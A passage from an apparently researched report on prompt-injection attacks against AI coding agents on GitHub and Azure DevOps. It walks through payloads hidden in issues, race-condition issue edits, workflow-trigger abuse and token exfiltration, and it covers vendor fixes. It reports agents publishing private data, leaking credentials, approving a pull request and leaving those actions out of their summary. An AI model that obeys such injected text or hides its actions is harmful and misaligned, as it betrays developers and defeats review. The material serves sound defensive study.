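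The human steps are also untested. The researchers owned the project, chose a request that suited their backdoor and assigned the issue knowing what it contained. They invite readers of their post to check whether they would have caught the attack in the issue and pull request, but these readers already know there is something to find. In a fair test, reviewers would expect ordinary work and would receive the pull request, preferably among several harmless ones.

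Newer models might refuse this payload. In 2026, Nakibly and Babo tested five models on malicious issues and pull requests from public GitHub projects, and four never carried out the hidden instructions. But those payloads came from other attackers, and each was run only once per model, so the test doesn't show how the same models would respond to this one.

Nakibly and Babo also found that removing HTML comments stopped every attack that had worked in their test. Trail of Bits had already got around that defence by hiding its instruction outside HTML comments. Nakibly and Babo's survey would also have missed an issue built this way, because they looked only for HTML comments when searching issues for hidden text.

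### GitHub's response

GitHub does not appear to have replied directly to the demonstration, and the Trail of Bits post does not mention reporting the attack to GitHub before publication. A GitHub post from the same month discusses malicious issues, but it concerns the agent in VS Code.

Contributors to GitHub's MCP server project were already discussing hidden text in issues before the demonstration. In *Invisible character filtering*, SamMorrowDrums proposed removing it before the server passed issues to a model. The discussion listed HTML elements and attributes, comments, and invisible characters as possible hiding places. SamMorrowDrums did not expect the filter to prevent prompt injection, but meant it to let users see an attack when they checked the agent's actions. Under the proposal, software that ran without such checks should treat everything it received as potentially hostile.

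GitHub (2025) came closest to an answer about the assigned agent on November 25, when it published its security principles for agents. The company said it attempts to remove text hidden with Unicode or HTML tags before the agent receives an issue. This wording could include the picture element, but the post's only worked example is invisible Unicode, and the post does not mention Trail of Bits. GitHub also said the filtering ensures that only clearly visible information reaches the agent, but an attempt at removal cannot guarantee this.

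GitHub also said in that post that the agent reads comments only from people with write access. This rule would not have stopped the attack, because the payload was in the issue's description.

GitHub may since have blocked the hiding method that Trail of Bits used, but neither GitHub nor Microsoft has documented a fix. GitHub's later documentation mentions only filtering "hidden characters", and Microsoft's gives the example of HTML comments, which GitHub was already removing when the attack succeeded.

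## Issues rewritten after a maintainer assigned them to Copilot

GitHub released Copilot as an agent that maintainers can assign issues to, in a public preview on May 19, 2025. Two days later, the security researcher Adnan Khan reported that an attacker could change an issue after a maintainer had assigned it to Copilot but before Copilot fetched the text. Copilot would then receive a malicious request instead of the harmless one the maintainer had approved. Khan described the attack in *Copilot or Coconspirator*, which appeared on Khan's website, adnanthekhan, on January 7, 2026.

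In the Trail of Bits demonstration, the issue's raw text contained the payload from the start, and the lock-file backdoor could not take effect until someone merged Copilot's pull request. Khan's attack added the payload after the maintainer had read the issue, and the code Copilot wrote could run without a merge.

### The gap between assigning and reading

The attack exploits a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, which lets an attacker change something after a person has checked and approved it but before a program uses it. Here, the maintainer checked the issue's text and Copilot used it a moment later, but the stranger who had posted the issue could edit it in between.

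| Order | Event | Issue text at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker posts a feature request | Harmless |
| 2 | The maintainer reads the request | Harmless |
| 3 | The maintainer assigns the issue to Copilot | Harmless |
| 4 | The attacker edits the issue | Malicious |
| 5 | Copilot fetches the issue and starts work | Malicious |
| 6 | The attacker restores the original text and deletes the record of the edit | Harmless |
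| 7 | The maintainer looks at the issue again | Harmless |

In BoostSecurity's *Split-Second Side Doors*, François Proulx, who found the same flaw independently, puts the gap between a maintainer assigning the issue and Copilot reading it at about three seconds. That is little time for a person but plenty for a script that watches the issue and submits the edit automatically.

A maintainer who fetched the issue's raw text through GitHub's API at the time of assignment would still have found nothing wrong. After the attacker restored the issue, the remaining evidence was in Copilot's work.

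### What the edited issue requested

In Khan's test, the issue asked for a document on human-friendly ways of developing software. The edited version contained a link labelled as a reference. Khan wrote instructions for Copilot at the end of the link's address, where extra data for the site can go. The instructions were to add an automatic style check for incoming pull requests, use a particular tool for the check, and pass that tool an access key stored by the project.

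Many projects automatically check the style of incoming code, so Khan's instructions read like another item in a feature request. Khan therefore did not need a fake conversation or cover story like those in the Trail of Bits payload.

Khan acknowledges that few maintainers inspect the full address behind a link, so the payload might often have worked without the last-second edit. Khan also got instructions to Copilot through an image's alternative text, which the page does not normally display, until GitHub blocked that method. The edit made the flaw more serious because a careful maintainer can find hidden text, but not text that the attacker has not yet written. Khan lists the report as high severity because the victim only had to assign an issue to Copilot, as GitHub intends people to do.

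### How an outsider could run Copilot's file

The style check was a workflow, a file that tells GitHub Actions, GitHub's build pipeline service, what to run and which event should start it. Khan's attack targeted the project's secrets, which are the passwords and access keys the project stores for its workflows to use, and the temporary token that GitHub gives each job for working with the repository.

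GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* compares two triggers that let a pull request start a workflow. With the ordinary trigger, `pull_request`, GitHub takes the workflow file from the pull request. An outsider may have written that file, so GitHub withholds the project's secrets, limits the token to reading and can hold the run for approval. With `pull_request_target`, GitHub takes the file from the project's repository and therefore supplies the secrets and a token that can make changes. Projects use this privileged trigger for tasks such as labelling outsiders' pull requests.

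The weakness was that the file could come from any branch in the project's repository that a pull request proposed to change, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). Outsiders cannot write to those branches, so the files on them seemed safe to run. But Copilot could write to one of them, and it was now following a stranger's instructions.

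The rest of the attack needed nothing from the maintainer:

1. Copilot committed the workflow to its new branch and set it to start on the privileged trigger.

2. The attacker opened a pull request from a fork, naming Copilot's branch as the one to change.

3. GitHub took the workflow from Copilot's branch and ran it immediately, with access to the project's secrets.

4. The workflow loaded the supposed style checker, which the attacker had published. It could then copy the secrets from the memory of the machine running the job.

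The instructions mentioned only one access key, but the workflow looked it up in a way that made GitHub load every secret the repository could use. As in the Trail of Bits attack, the malicious code was outside the repository, and Copilot added only a reference to it.

The attack did not require anyone to merge Copilot's pull request or the attacker's. The attacker also obtained a token with full write access, and could use it to change the project's code directly wherever its branch rules allowed. A short workflow file on an unreviewed branch could therefore lead to much larger changes than Copilot had made. Khan does not report using the attack on anyone else's project and does not say how often Copilot followed the instructions.

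GitHub states in its current documentation that Copilot can read only the secrets a project sets aside for it, not the repository's pipeline secrets. Khan got around this kind of limit by having Copilot write a file that ran elsewhere, with more access than Copilot had.

### Why the approval rule did not apply

GitHub had foreseen that Copilot might write an unsafe workflow. On April 15, 2025, a month before the agent's release, GitHub (2025) announced the rule that holds back Copilot's workflow runs until someone approves them. GitHub would delete any run still waiting after 30 days.

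This rule depended on who had started the run, not who had written the workflow. If Copilot's own commit had started the style check, the run would have waited for a maintainer, but the attacker's pull request started it, so the rule did not cover it. GitHub's approval rules for outsiders' pull requests did not cover it either, because they apply only to the ordinary trigger.

GitHub says in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) that it treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. The comparison holds for starting a workflow run, but Copilot's code goes onto a branch in the project's own repository instead of staying in a fork, as an outside contributor's does. In May 2025, a workflow on that branch had the same standing as one written by a trusted developer.

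Khan contrasts this arrangement with GitHub's treatment of Dependabot, its tool for updating dependencies automatically. Workflows that Dependabot starts get a read-only token and a separate set of secrets, because an update may bring in malicious code. For Copilot, GitHub allowed privileged runs and relied on manual approval alone.

### What the attack required of the maintainer

For the attack to work, the project had to have Copilot enabled and accept issues from strangers, and a maintainer had to assign the attacker's issue to Copilot. The attacker then had to rewrite the issue in time, and Copilot had to follow the new text. The pipeline also had to have secrets or permissions worth taking. The attacker needed no access beyond an ordinary GitHub account.

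Unlike attacks that rely on hidden text, which work when a maintainer does not look closely enough, Khan's attack worked equally well against a careful maintainer, because the issue was harmless until after the maintainer had assigned it to Copilot. A maintainer could probably have prevented this by copying the request into a new issue, which the attacker could not have edited, but had no obvious reason to do so.

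Careful review of the pull request could also come too late, because the attacker could start the workflow as soon as the file was on the branch. The workflow could expose the project's secrets before a reviewer rejected the file.

Some settings could have limited the damage even if no one noticed the attack. BoostSecurity recommends keeping important secrets in a protected group that a job can use only after a designated person approves it, which would have made the malicious job wait for approval before it reached those secrets. It also recommends a rule that lets only administrators push changes to workflow files, which would have kept Copilot from adding the workflow.

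### The same flaw in other bots

A bot that did not use a language model led Proulx to the flaw. The bot tested outsiders' code for NVIDIA's CUDA Quantum project. When a maintainer approved a pull request with a short comment, the bot copied the code from the outsider's fork to a branch in the project's repository. In a laboratory copy of this setup, Proulx's team used a script that waited for the comment and pushed a malicious workflow to the fork before the bot copied the code. The script could then restore the version the maintainer had reviewed.

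The team reported this to NVIDIA in April 2025, about seven weeks before Khan's report to GitHub. After GitHub released the Copilot agent, Proulx recognized the same pattern there. The NVIDIA bot copied whatever code was in the fork, so the attacker had to supply the finished workflow, whereas Copilot could write the workflow from the attacker's description in ordinary language.

BoostSecurity reported the Copilot flaw to GitHub on June 3, and GitHub marked the report as a duplicate the next day. Khan credits Proulx with an independent discovery, although Proulx's team had tested the NVIDIA attack with a tool that Khan wrote. GitHub had already closed the trigger that Khan used by June 3. BoostSecurity does not say whether its whole attack still worked that day, but an issue could still be changed after a maintainer assigned it and before Copilot read it.

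NVIDIA fixed its bot by making maintainers include the identifier of the commit they were approving. Any later change to the code produces a commit with a different identifier, so the approval no longer matches. Assigning an issue involves no such identifier. BoostSecurity describes Copilot's flaw as a failure to check that the issue was last edited before it was assigned, which suggests comparing the two times as a fix.

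Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. Jupyter Notebook, a popular tool for working with Python, had a workflow that updated test screenshots when a maintainer asked for it in a comment. In 2024 its developers added a check that nobody had changed the code after the comment. But the check tried to read the time of the last change from a part of GitHub's data that didn't contain it, and the workflow carried on as if the check had passed. The researcher who reported the original flaw had reviewed this fix without noticing the mistake. Proulx found it in the summer of 2025, and the project disabled the workflow in November.

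### GitHub's fixes, from May to December 2025

GitHub first stopped pull requests aimed at branches created by Copilot from starting workflows through the privileged trigger. Khan's post dates this change to May 22 in the text and May 23 in the timeline, so GitHub acted within one or two days of the report. An attacker could still swap the text of an issue, but could no longer use this trigger to run what Copilot wrote.

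In July GitHub fixed the race condition that let an attacker edit an issue after a maintainer had assigned it but before Copilot read it. GitHub paid Khan a bounty on July 31 and confirmed the fix when BoostSecurity asked in November. Neither Khan nor Proulx explains how the fix works. GitHub's instructions for assigning issues cover comments added after assignment, but not edits made to the title or description after that point.

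The third change applied to every project on GitHub. Since December 8, 2025, the privileged trigger has taken workflow files only from the default branch. GitHub said it made the change not because of Copilot but because attackers had been exploiting old, unsafe workflows on neglected branches after developers had fixed them on the main one. The change still covers Khan's method more broadly than the May fix did, since it applies whether Copilot, another company's agent or a bot wrote the file. To use this trigger, an attacker would now need someone to merge the workflow into the default branch.

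In June 2026, GitHub (2026) restricted the trigger further by stopping the standard workflow step for downloading code from fetching an outsider's pull request in common unsafe cases. This would have done little to stop Khan, whose malicious code came from a separately published tool. A larger change was due on December 2, 2026, a month later than first planned. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) says public repositories will block the trigger unless their administrators explicitly allow it.

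### Approval after the fixes

An issue can still cause Copilot to write a malicious workflow, and the approval rule is still the main safeguard against that workflow running before a merge. Khan predicted that developers would tire of approving Copilot's runs and automate the approvals, which would leave the initial reading of the issue as the only real check.

In March 2026, two months after Khan's post, GitHub gave repository administrators the option to let Copilot's workflows run without approval, so that Copilot's work gets tested sooner. The default still requires approval, and GitHub warns that without it, unreviewed code from Copilot may gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. On a project that turns approval off, an attacker might not need a trigger of their own, because Copilot's commit could start the workflow. A payload hidden in the issue from the start could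 then be enough, even though GitHub has fixed the race condition.

Administrators can also set stricter rules through policies that GitHub (2026) released in public preview in June 2026. These policies set which events may start workflows and who may trigger those events, and administrators can name Copilot as one of the actors. GitHub checks the policies before a run begins, so a commit that changes a workflow file cannot override them.

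### Khan's second report

Khan sent GitHub a second report on May 22, 2025, about another way to exploit the same general behavior. The method presumably differs from the one in the first report, which covered the theft of secrets through the privileged trigger, but Khan is withholding the details until GitHub fixes the vulnerability. In October Khan asked about progress, and GitHub replied that it would check with its engineers. Khan retested the vulnerability on December 2 and found that it still worked.

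The platform-wide change took effect six days after that test, but Khan's post, published a month later, still describes the second vulnerability as awaiting a fix. That description was unchanged in July 2026, and Khan does not appear to have disclosed the details since. Khan also assures Copilot's users in the post that attackers can no longer change issues, trick the agent and run workflows without approval. This fits the fixes Khan lists for the first report, but outsiders cannot judge whether it holds for the second.

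## Agents working through a developer's own account

The Copilot agent in the Trail of Bits and Khan attacks could change only the repository where a maintainer had assigned it an issue. An agent that works through a developer's own account can often reach all of that developer's projects, so an issue on a public project can affect private projects that the person who posted the issue cannot see.

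The agent gets its access to GitHub from a token, a string of characters that software sends in place of a password. GitHub checks which repositories the token covers and whether it permits reading or writing, then carries out any request within those limits. These checks can't distinguish a request the developer wanted from one the agent made because of a stranger's instructions.

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, receives text from untrusted sources and has a way to send data out. Most useful agents fit this description, according to *Invisible Ink* (2026), an article from the security company Secure.com. In the main published attacks on such agents, researchers stole data or tokens, or launched a program, rather than inserting malicious code into a project. But an agent that can publish a private file can often commit code too, and a stolen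 token may let the attacker commit code directly.

### Private data published in a pull request

GitHub's official MCP server passes an agent's requests to GitHub and returns the results. *GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by the security firm Invariant Labs on May 26, 2025, describes how an issue made an agent connected to this server publish its user's private information.

The researchers set up a demonstration account with one public repository, which held a simple Pacman game, and several private ones, which held personal projects and sensitive details about the user. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, and used the model Claude 4 Opus. The attack went as follows:

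1. Acting as the attacker, the researchers posted an issue containing a payload on the Pacman repository.

2. Acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude to look at that repository's open issues.

3. Claude fetched the issues through the MCP server and read the payload.

4. Claude followed the payload and collected information from the private repositories.

5. Claude put this information in a commit and opened a pull request with it on the Pacman repository.

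The pull request was public, so an attacker could have read it just by opening the page. It revealed the name of a private project, the owner's salary and the owner's plan to move to South America.

Invariant calls such a sequence a "toxic agent flow". Every tool was genuine and worked as intended, and the harm came from the order in which the agent used them. Earlier attacks through MCP had relied on tools that an attacker had tampered with. The company found the flow with an automated analyzer it was offering to customers, so the post is partly an advertisement, but it includes a full record of the session.

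### Why the same access matters for code

Claude committed private data rather than malicious code, but it used the same write access that an agent needs to change a program. Changing code in the same repository would have required no further permission from GitHub. Invariant does not report trying an attack that inserts code, and Claude might have been more reluctant to write an obvious backdoor than a passage about the project's owner.

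Malicious code in the same pull request would also have needed someone to merge or run it before it did anything. But the leak was complete once the pull request was public, and closing it would not have made the information secret again.

Commits made with a developer's credentials normally appear under that developer's name, so colleagues might examine them less suspiciously than work labelled as Copilot's and be more likely to merge them. If the token allowed the agent to write to the default branch and no rule required a review, the agent could skip the pull request altogether. It could also change private repositories, where an outsider cannot post an issue or propose code. These are inferences from the access the agent had, and Invariant demonstrated only the leak.

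### Broad tokens and habitual approval

The attack required a token that covered both the public repository and the private ones. With a token limited to the Pacman repository, Claude would have had nothing private to read. Developers can restrict tokens like this, but Invariant considers fixed limits too rigid for many uses of an agent. A developer with several projects would have to keep changing the token's settings or switching tokens, and may prefer one that covers everything.

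The public repository also had to accept issues from strangers, and its owner had to ask the agent to read them. This is a smaller step than assigning an issue to Copilot, because a maintainer who assigns an issue has chosen it and usually read it first, while a developer may ask an agent to look at the open issues to avoid reading them all.

Finally, the attack depended on the owner allowing the tool calls. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each call by default, so the owner could have noticed that a question about Pacman had led Claude into private repositories. According to Invariant, many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching what the agent does, though its post gives no figures. Even a user who checks each call can easily miss that together they publish a secret, because listing issues, reading a file and opening a pull request are all routine.

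### Why the server alone could not prevent it

Invariant describes the finding as a critical vulnerability affecting GitHub's MCP server, but attributes it to the design of the whole system, not to a flaw in the server's code. The server receives requests to list issues, then read a private repository, then open a pull request, and the token permits all three. The server does not receive the developer's original question, so it cannot check whether the developer wanted that sequence. Invariant concludes that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone, and that the protection has to come from the software running the agent.

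The argument is a convincing reason not to expect a complete fix from the server. Measures on the server can still help, though, and GitHub later added some restrictions there.

Invariant also states that the vulnerability affects any agent that uses the server, whatever the model. Any agent with the same token can make the same calls, but models may differ in whether they follow the instructions in a given issue. The published demonstration covers only one model in one application. The company adds that many ready-made detectors for prompt injection miss the attack, but it does not name them or give results.

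### One repository per session

Invariant's main proposal is to limit an agent to one repository per session. The company's product Guardrails enforces this limit by inspecting the agent's tool calls. Each call that acts on a repository includes the repository's name and owner. Guardrails compares these with the ones in earlier calls from the same session, and reports a violation if either has changed.

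In the demonstration, Claude's first call would have named the Pacman repository. The rule would then have blocked its next call, to a private repository, before any private data entered the model's context. The rule does not depend on recognizing the payload or on the model's judgement, so an attacker could not get the agent out of the Pacman repository by rewording the issue.

The rule makes some legitimate work harder. A developer who wants to change a shared library and then update the application that uses it would need a separate session for each, and would have to transfer any necessary information between them. The rule also covers only the tools on its list, so a search tool that returned results from all of a user's repositories might bypass it, as might a second MCP server with access to private documents.

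Invariant's rule protects private repositories from text in public ones, but it has a more serious gap for malicious code. If an issue persuades the agent to add a backdoor to the same project, every call is to the same repository and the rule never applies. The Trail of Bits attack would not have broken the rule, because the script came from an ordinary download and the changed lock file was in the project itself.

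Invariant also recommends continuously monitoring the agent's calls, again with one of Invariant's own tools. Monitoring would give investigators a record and might reveal that a session had moved from one repository to another. Unless the tool could also block calls, it might report the leak only after the pull request was public.

### Stolen tokens in VS Code

In the same week as Invariant's post, a GitHub researcher was testing agent mode in VS Code, in which Copilot uses tools on the developer's machine. GitHub published the results in August 2025. In each test, the researcher put a payload in an issue and asked Copilot about that issue, which Copilot then fetched through the GitHub MCP server.

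VS Code asks for confirmation before running any tool from an MCP server or any built-in tool that its developers consider sensitive. It runs some other built-in tools automatically, including the one for reading files, because constant questions would make the agent tedious to use. A user who had asked about an issue would naturally let Copilot fetch it, so the researcher looked for harmful actions that Copilot could take afterwards without asking again.

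Two of the attacks stole a GitHub token that Copilot stored in a file on the machine. Copilot could read the file without confirmation, so the researcher only needed a way to send the token out. VS Code's tool for fetching web pages skipped confirmation for a list of trusted domains that included GitHub's. But VS Code checked each address against a text pattern without first working out which site it led to. The researcher got past the check with an address that led to an outside site but contained GitHub's domain name further along.

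The payload made Copilot carry out the attack in stages. Copilot's software added a fixed sentence to the conversation after every tool call, and the payload used this sentence as the signal for the next stage. The model, GPT-4o, read the token, fetched the outside page with the token in the URL, and then gave the user a reassuring answer instead of a summary of the issue.

GitHub fixed this by no longer using the list of trusted domains for the fetch tool, which now requires confirmation before opening any new address. The researcher then found a similar gap in Simple Browser, a tool meant for previewing websites that run on the developer's own machine. It could also open outside sites without confirmation, so Copilot leaked the token again. Simple Browser now requires confirmation for new addresses as well.

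The tests ended when the token reached an outside server. GitHub's post does not list the token's permissions, so it is unclear how much an attacker could have changed with it. If it allowed writing to the developer's repositories, the attacker could have committed malicious code without involving Copilot again.

### A command that ran before the review

The researcher's attack on VS Code's settings worked because those settings include the commands that start MCP servers. Copilot replaced the GitHub server's command with one that opened the computer's calculator, and VS Code ran it before the researcher could review the edit. A user could see the edit on the screen, so this attack is more noticeable than the token leaks, but clicking "undo" would not have reversed what the command had already done.

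GitHub demonstrated only that the attack could open a calculator. Security researchers often do this to prove that they can run a program of their choice without doing damage. An attacker could have used a harmful command instead, without needing the model to write any malicious code. That command would presumably have run with the developer's own permissions on the computer, which could include changing local copies of projects and using saved credentials to publish the changes.

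Two outside researchers also reported that the agent's edits took effect immediately. Johann Rehberger, of the security blog Embrace the Red, changed a setting so that VS Code approved the agent's tools automatically. Markus Vervier, of the firm Persistent Security, reported a similar vulnerability.

VS Code's ban on edits outside the open project stops the GitHub researcher's attack but not Rehberger's, which changed a settings file inside the project. For such cases, GitHub was adding a confirmation step before any edit to a sensitive file, including configuration files. When the post appeared, only Insiders, the preview edition of VS Code, had this protection.

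### Getting the models to obey

The models often did not follow the researcher's instructions at first. The researcher had more success after adding a condition that was already true, such as requiring the issue to have a certain date. Referring to other parts of the conversation also helped, as did copying Copilot's standing instructions and inserting a new one among them. The copied instructions could work even though VS Code had labelled the text as tool output.

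The researcher could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 into doing something other than what the user had asked. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the best trained to resist, but the researcher could still trick it reliably. GitHub's post gives no success rates, and these models are now well over a year old, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

The post also notes that VS Code ran the models at a temperature of zero, which minimizes the randomness in their answers. This gives programmers more consistent results, but it also helps attackers, because a payload that works in their own editor is more likely to work again in a victim's. The conditions would not match exactly, because VS Code also sends files from the victim's project to the model.

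Most of GitHub's fixes restrict what the agent can do after the model has been fooled. Users can choose which tools the agent has, and organizations can disable some features by policy. GitHub also recommends restricted mode, which turns off Copilot Chat in projects the user doesn't trust. This is useful for code downloaded from a stranger, but it would not have helped in these tests if the developer had trusted the project, because the payload was in an issue, not in the project's files.

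### A Codespace opened from an issue

GitHub's post also recommends running the agent in a separate environment such as a Codespace, a workspace on GitHub's servers that a developer can use through a browser or VS Code. A malicious command that runs there cannot directly access the developer's computer. But a Codespace has its own credentials, and in February 2026 Orca Security published RoguePilot, an attack that used an issue to steal them.

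Developers can open a Codespace from a repository, a commit, a pull request or an issue. When they opened one from an issue, GitHub immediately gave Copilot the issue's description as a prompt. The attacker's text was therefore the prompt, and the developer only had to click a button for working on the issue with the agent. In the attacks on Claude Desktop and VS Code, the developer wrote a request first, and the agent read the attacker's text later.

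Orca tested this with a harmless request for a dark color scheme, followed by a line telling Copilot to talk like a pirate, which it did. Orca then used HTML comments to hide such a line from the developer. Trail of Bits had found in 2025 that GitHub removed HTML comments before passing an issue to the assigned agent. Orca reported that they still reached Copilot in a Codespace, so GitHub evidently did not apply the same filter in both products.

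The attack targeted a token that GitHub creates for each Codespace, which usually permits both reading and writing in the repository. The Codespace keeps a copy in a file outside the project's folder, where Copilot's file tools are not supposed to reach. Orca got around this in several steps:

1. The attacker opened a pull request that added a symbolic link, a small file that redirects any program that opens it to another file. This one led to the file containing the token.

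2. The attacker posted an issue that mentioned the pull request and contained the payload.

3. A developer opened a Codespace from the issue, which gave Copilot the payload.

4. Copilot switched to the pull request's version of the project, as the payload instructed, and so brought the link into the project's folder.

5. Copilot opened the link. The restriction on its tools took account of where the link was but not where it led, so Copilot received the token.

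6. Copilot created a data file in the JSON format and put the token in the web address of the file's schema, a document that defines what such a file may contain. The editor automatically tried to download the schema, which sent the token to Orca's server.

In the last step, the editor sent the request as part of its normal handling of JSON files, so Copilot did not have to open a web page, and the confirmations GitHub had added to the fetch tool and Simple Browser did not apply. Orca's researcher already knew the method from earlier work with Ari Marzouk on Cursor, another code editor with an AI agent. Cursor's developers had responded by disabling automatic schema downloads by default, but Codespaces still had them enabled.

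Orca describes the result as a full repository takeover, but its published steps end when the token reaches the outside server and do not include a malicious commit. An attacker with a write token could commit code directly instead of persuading Copilot to produce it. The developer who opened the Codespace would presumably need write access too, since otherwise the token should not have it. The project's review rules would determine whether the attacker's code could go straight into the default branch. The token would usually cover only one repository, so the attacker could reach fewer repositories than with the broad token in Invariant's demonstration.

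Orca reports that GitHub responded promptly and worked with the company to fix the flaw, and The Hacker News reported that Microsoft had patched it. Orca's post does not identify which part of the attack the patch blocked. This matters because the possible fixes prevent different things. Turning off schema downloads would block one way of sending data out, and making Copilot's tools check where links lead would protect the file containing the token. Neither would stop Copilot from taking its first prompt from a stranger. Orca recommends both changes. It also recommends that vendors stop prompting agents automatically and give tokens shorter lives and fewer permissions.

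### A reviewer's agent in Azure DevOps

A pull request can exploit a developer's access in the same way as an issue. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reported in July that hidden instructions could make agents access sensitive data with a developer's permissions. Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for hosting code, planning work and running build pipelines. Manifold Security published the original research, by Francisco Rosales, on July 21.

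According to *Invisible Ink*, Rosales hid the payload in an HTML comment in a pull request's description. The reviewer's agent received the comment through Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps, which works with the credentials of whoever runs the agent. When the reviewer asked for a review of the pull request, the agent followed all of the hidden instructions:

- It approved the pull request.
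- It started the production release pipeline of another project, named Payments, to which the attacker had no access.
- It opened a confidential wiki page that held production secrets.
- It posted the contents of that page as a comment on the attacker's pull request.
- It left all of this out of its summary for the reviewer.

Manifold confirmed the attack on two agents that developers run from the command line, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. *Invisible Ink* does not report the number of attempts or the models the agents used.

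The attacker needed permission to open a pull request in one project, so they might be a contractor, a junior employee, or someone who had stolen such a person's password. Reviewers tend to be more senior and to have access to more projects, which makes their agents worth attacking. *Invisible Ink* also warns that many teams are moving to review agents that start automatically, so an attacker would not have to wait for someone to request a review.

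The demonstration came closer to releasing code than Invariant's did, but it inserted no malicious code. The pipeline belonged to a different project, so starting it would not by itself have released anything from the attacker's pull request, though it could have released whatever was ready in Payments at a time nobody had chosen. The approval is more relevant to malicious code, because if the pull request had contained a backdoor, the agent would have endorsed it in the reviewer's name, much as PR-Agent could approve a merge request in Amiet's tests. On a project that required one approval, only the merge would have remained.

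Microsoft had already built a defence called spotlighting against this kind of attack. It puts markers around untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. The MCP server applied it to wiki pages and pipeline output, but not to pull request descriptions, where Rosales had put the payload. Marking descriptions too would be a simple improvement, though the results of Ye and colleagues suggest that models would sometimes ignore the markers.

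Manifold reported the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which acknowledged and triaged the report. When *Invisible Ink* appeared on July 22, Microsoft had not released a fix, and the flaw had no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

Until there is a fix, *Invisible Ink* advises teams to limit the agent's token to the project under review and to remove the tools for running pipelines, reading wikis and posting comments. Limiting the token would have kept the agent out of Payments, as would Invariant's one-project rule. It would not have prevented the approval, because the attacker's pull request was in the project under review. To prevent that, a team would also have to remove the agent's ability to approve pull requests.

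## Plausible bug reports that lead agents to write vulnerable fixes

In most of the attacks on Copilot and on agents with a developer's token, the attacker wanted the agent to do something the maintainer or developer would have refused, so the attacker hid the payload, added it late or relied on nobody reading the issue. An attacker can instead write an ordinary bug report whose proposed fix makes the program less secure. Such a report contains no hidden text and no order to ignore anyone.

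This kind of issue contains no hidden text, so neither filtering for it nor comparing the raw Markdown with the rendered page exposes the attack. Labeling the issue as untrusted also helps little, because the maintainer has asked the agent to do what the issue describes. The attack can succeed if the agent accepts a stranger's idea of a good fix, even when it knows that the issue's text did not come from its user.

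### An error whose easiest repair removes a safety check

Suppose the recipe converter described earlier is a website where visitors open recipes by file name. The site rejects any name with two dots in a row, because two dots can mean "go up one folder" and a visitor could use them to open private files outside the recipe folder. A stranger reports that the site rejects a recipe named "stew..v2" and suggests deleting the check. The bug is real, since this name is harmless and the check is too crude.

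An agent that deletes the check fixes the reported error. The project's tests open several recipes and confirm that the right text comes back, and the agent adds another for the stew. They all pass because they only make requests the site should accept. No test requests a file outside the folder and checks that the site refuses, so the problem isn't caught.

The reviewer sees one deleted line and one new test. To object, the reviewer would have to work out why the line was there and remember that visitors supply the file name. A safer fix would resolve the requested file's full path and refuse the request only if that path lay outside the recipe folder.

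Models can write vulnerable code that passes its tests even without an attacker's influence. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), Kimi 2.6 wrote three programs that reassemble network messages from fragments. Its instructions included a rule about overlapping fragments, but the programs never checked for overlap. All three passed the full public test suite, yet 22 of the 25 attacks with a clear outcome succeeded against them.

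Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, got an agent to remove a real security check from a copy of Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Django's developers had added the check to fix a vulnerability. It made the function that strips HTML tags from text stop with an error when it met a long run of unfinished tags, which could otherwise keep a server busy. In their bug report, the researchers complained that the check rejected legitimate pages, listed the lines to remove, and acknowledged that those lines were a security fix. The agent removed them, and neither GitHub's code scanner, CodeQL, nor Copilot's automatic review flagged the change.

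A reviewer who read the code closely could have found a mistake in the bug report. It attributed the problem to long tags, such as those with long attributes, but the check applied only if an unclosed stretch of at least 1,000 characters also contained 50 or more opening brackets, which few legitimate pages would have.

### Fifty-one malicious bug reports

The Django report was one of 51 that Przymus and colleagues tested on copies of five well-known Python projects. They generated the reports with Devstral, a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. For the more elaborate attacks, their software gave the model relevant files and past commits. For reports meant to undo security fixes, they told the model to write like a hurried, annoyed developer. They then gave the reports to SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.

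SWE-agent produced a patch, meaning a set of code changes, for every report. Two experts judged that 46 of the 51 patches achieved the attacker's goal. This 90% includes 13 reports meant only to waste time or add pointless files, all of which worked. The other 38 sought to make the project or its build pipeline insecure, and 33 succeeded:

| Attacker's goal | Reports | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Undo an earlier security fix | 14 | 13 |
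| Insert insecure code | 14 | 10 |
| Add test code that leaks secrets or runs remote commands in the build pipeline | 10 | 10 |

The projects' own tests offered some protection. Twelve of the 51 patches made the test suite fail. These included half of the patches that undid a security fix, probably because developers often add a test when they fix a vulnerability. All ten attacks on the build pipeline passed the tests. Patches counted as successes even if nobody merged them, so the results measure what the agent wrote, not what a project would have accepted.

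### One visible suggestion at the end of a real issue

A fix that breaks the program is easy to reject, so in *When “Correct” Is Not Safe*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2025) counted an attack as successful only if the agent's patch fixed the original bug, passed all the tests and contained the weakness the attacker wanted. They call this a "functionally correct yet vulnerable" patch.

The researchers took real issues from SWE-bench, a collection of past bugs in Python projects with tests for checking the fixes. They added a few lines of apparently helpful development advice to the end of each issue. The attacker had one attempt per issue, with no chance to see the agent's patch and reword the advice, and had no access to the model or the software around it.

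The study covered three open-source agents, Mini-SWE-Agent, SWE-Agent and OpenHands. Each ran on four models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2. Success across the 12 combinations depended heavily on the weakness:

| Weakness | What the added advice recommended | Success rate across the 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed private information | Recording sensitive values in a log to help with debugging | 15.0–56.3% |
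| Cross-site scripting | Showing a user's input on a web page without cleaning it | 0–27.4% |
| Code injection | Running text from a user as code | 0–13.8% |
| SQL injection | Building database commands directly from a user's text | 0–2.8% |

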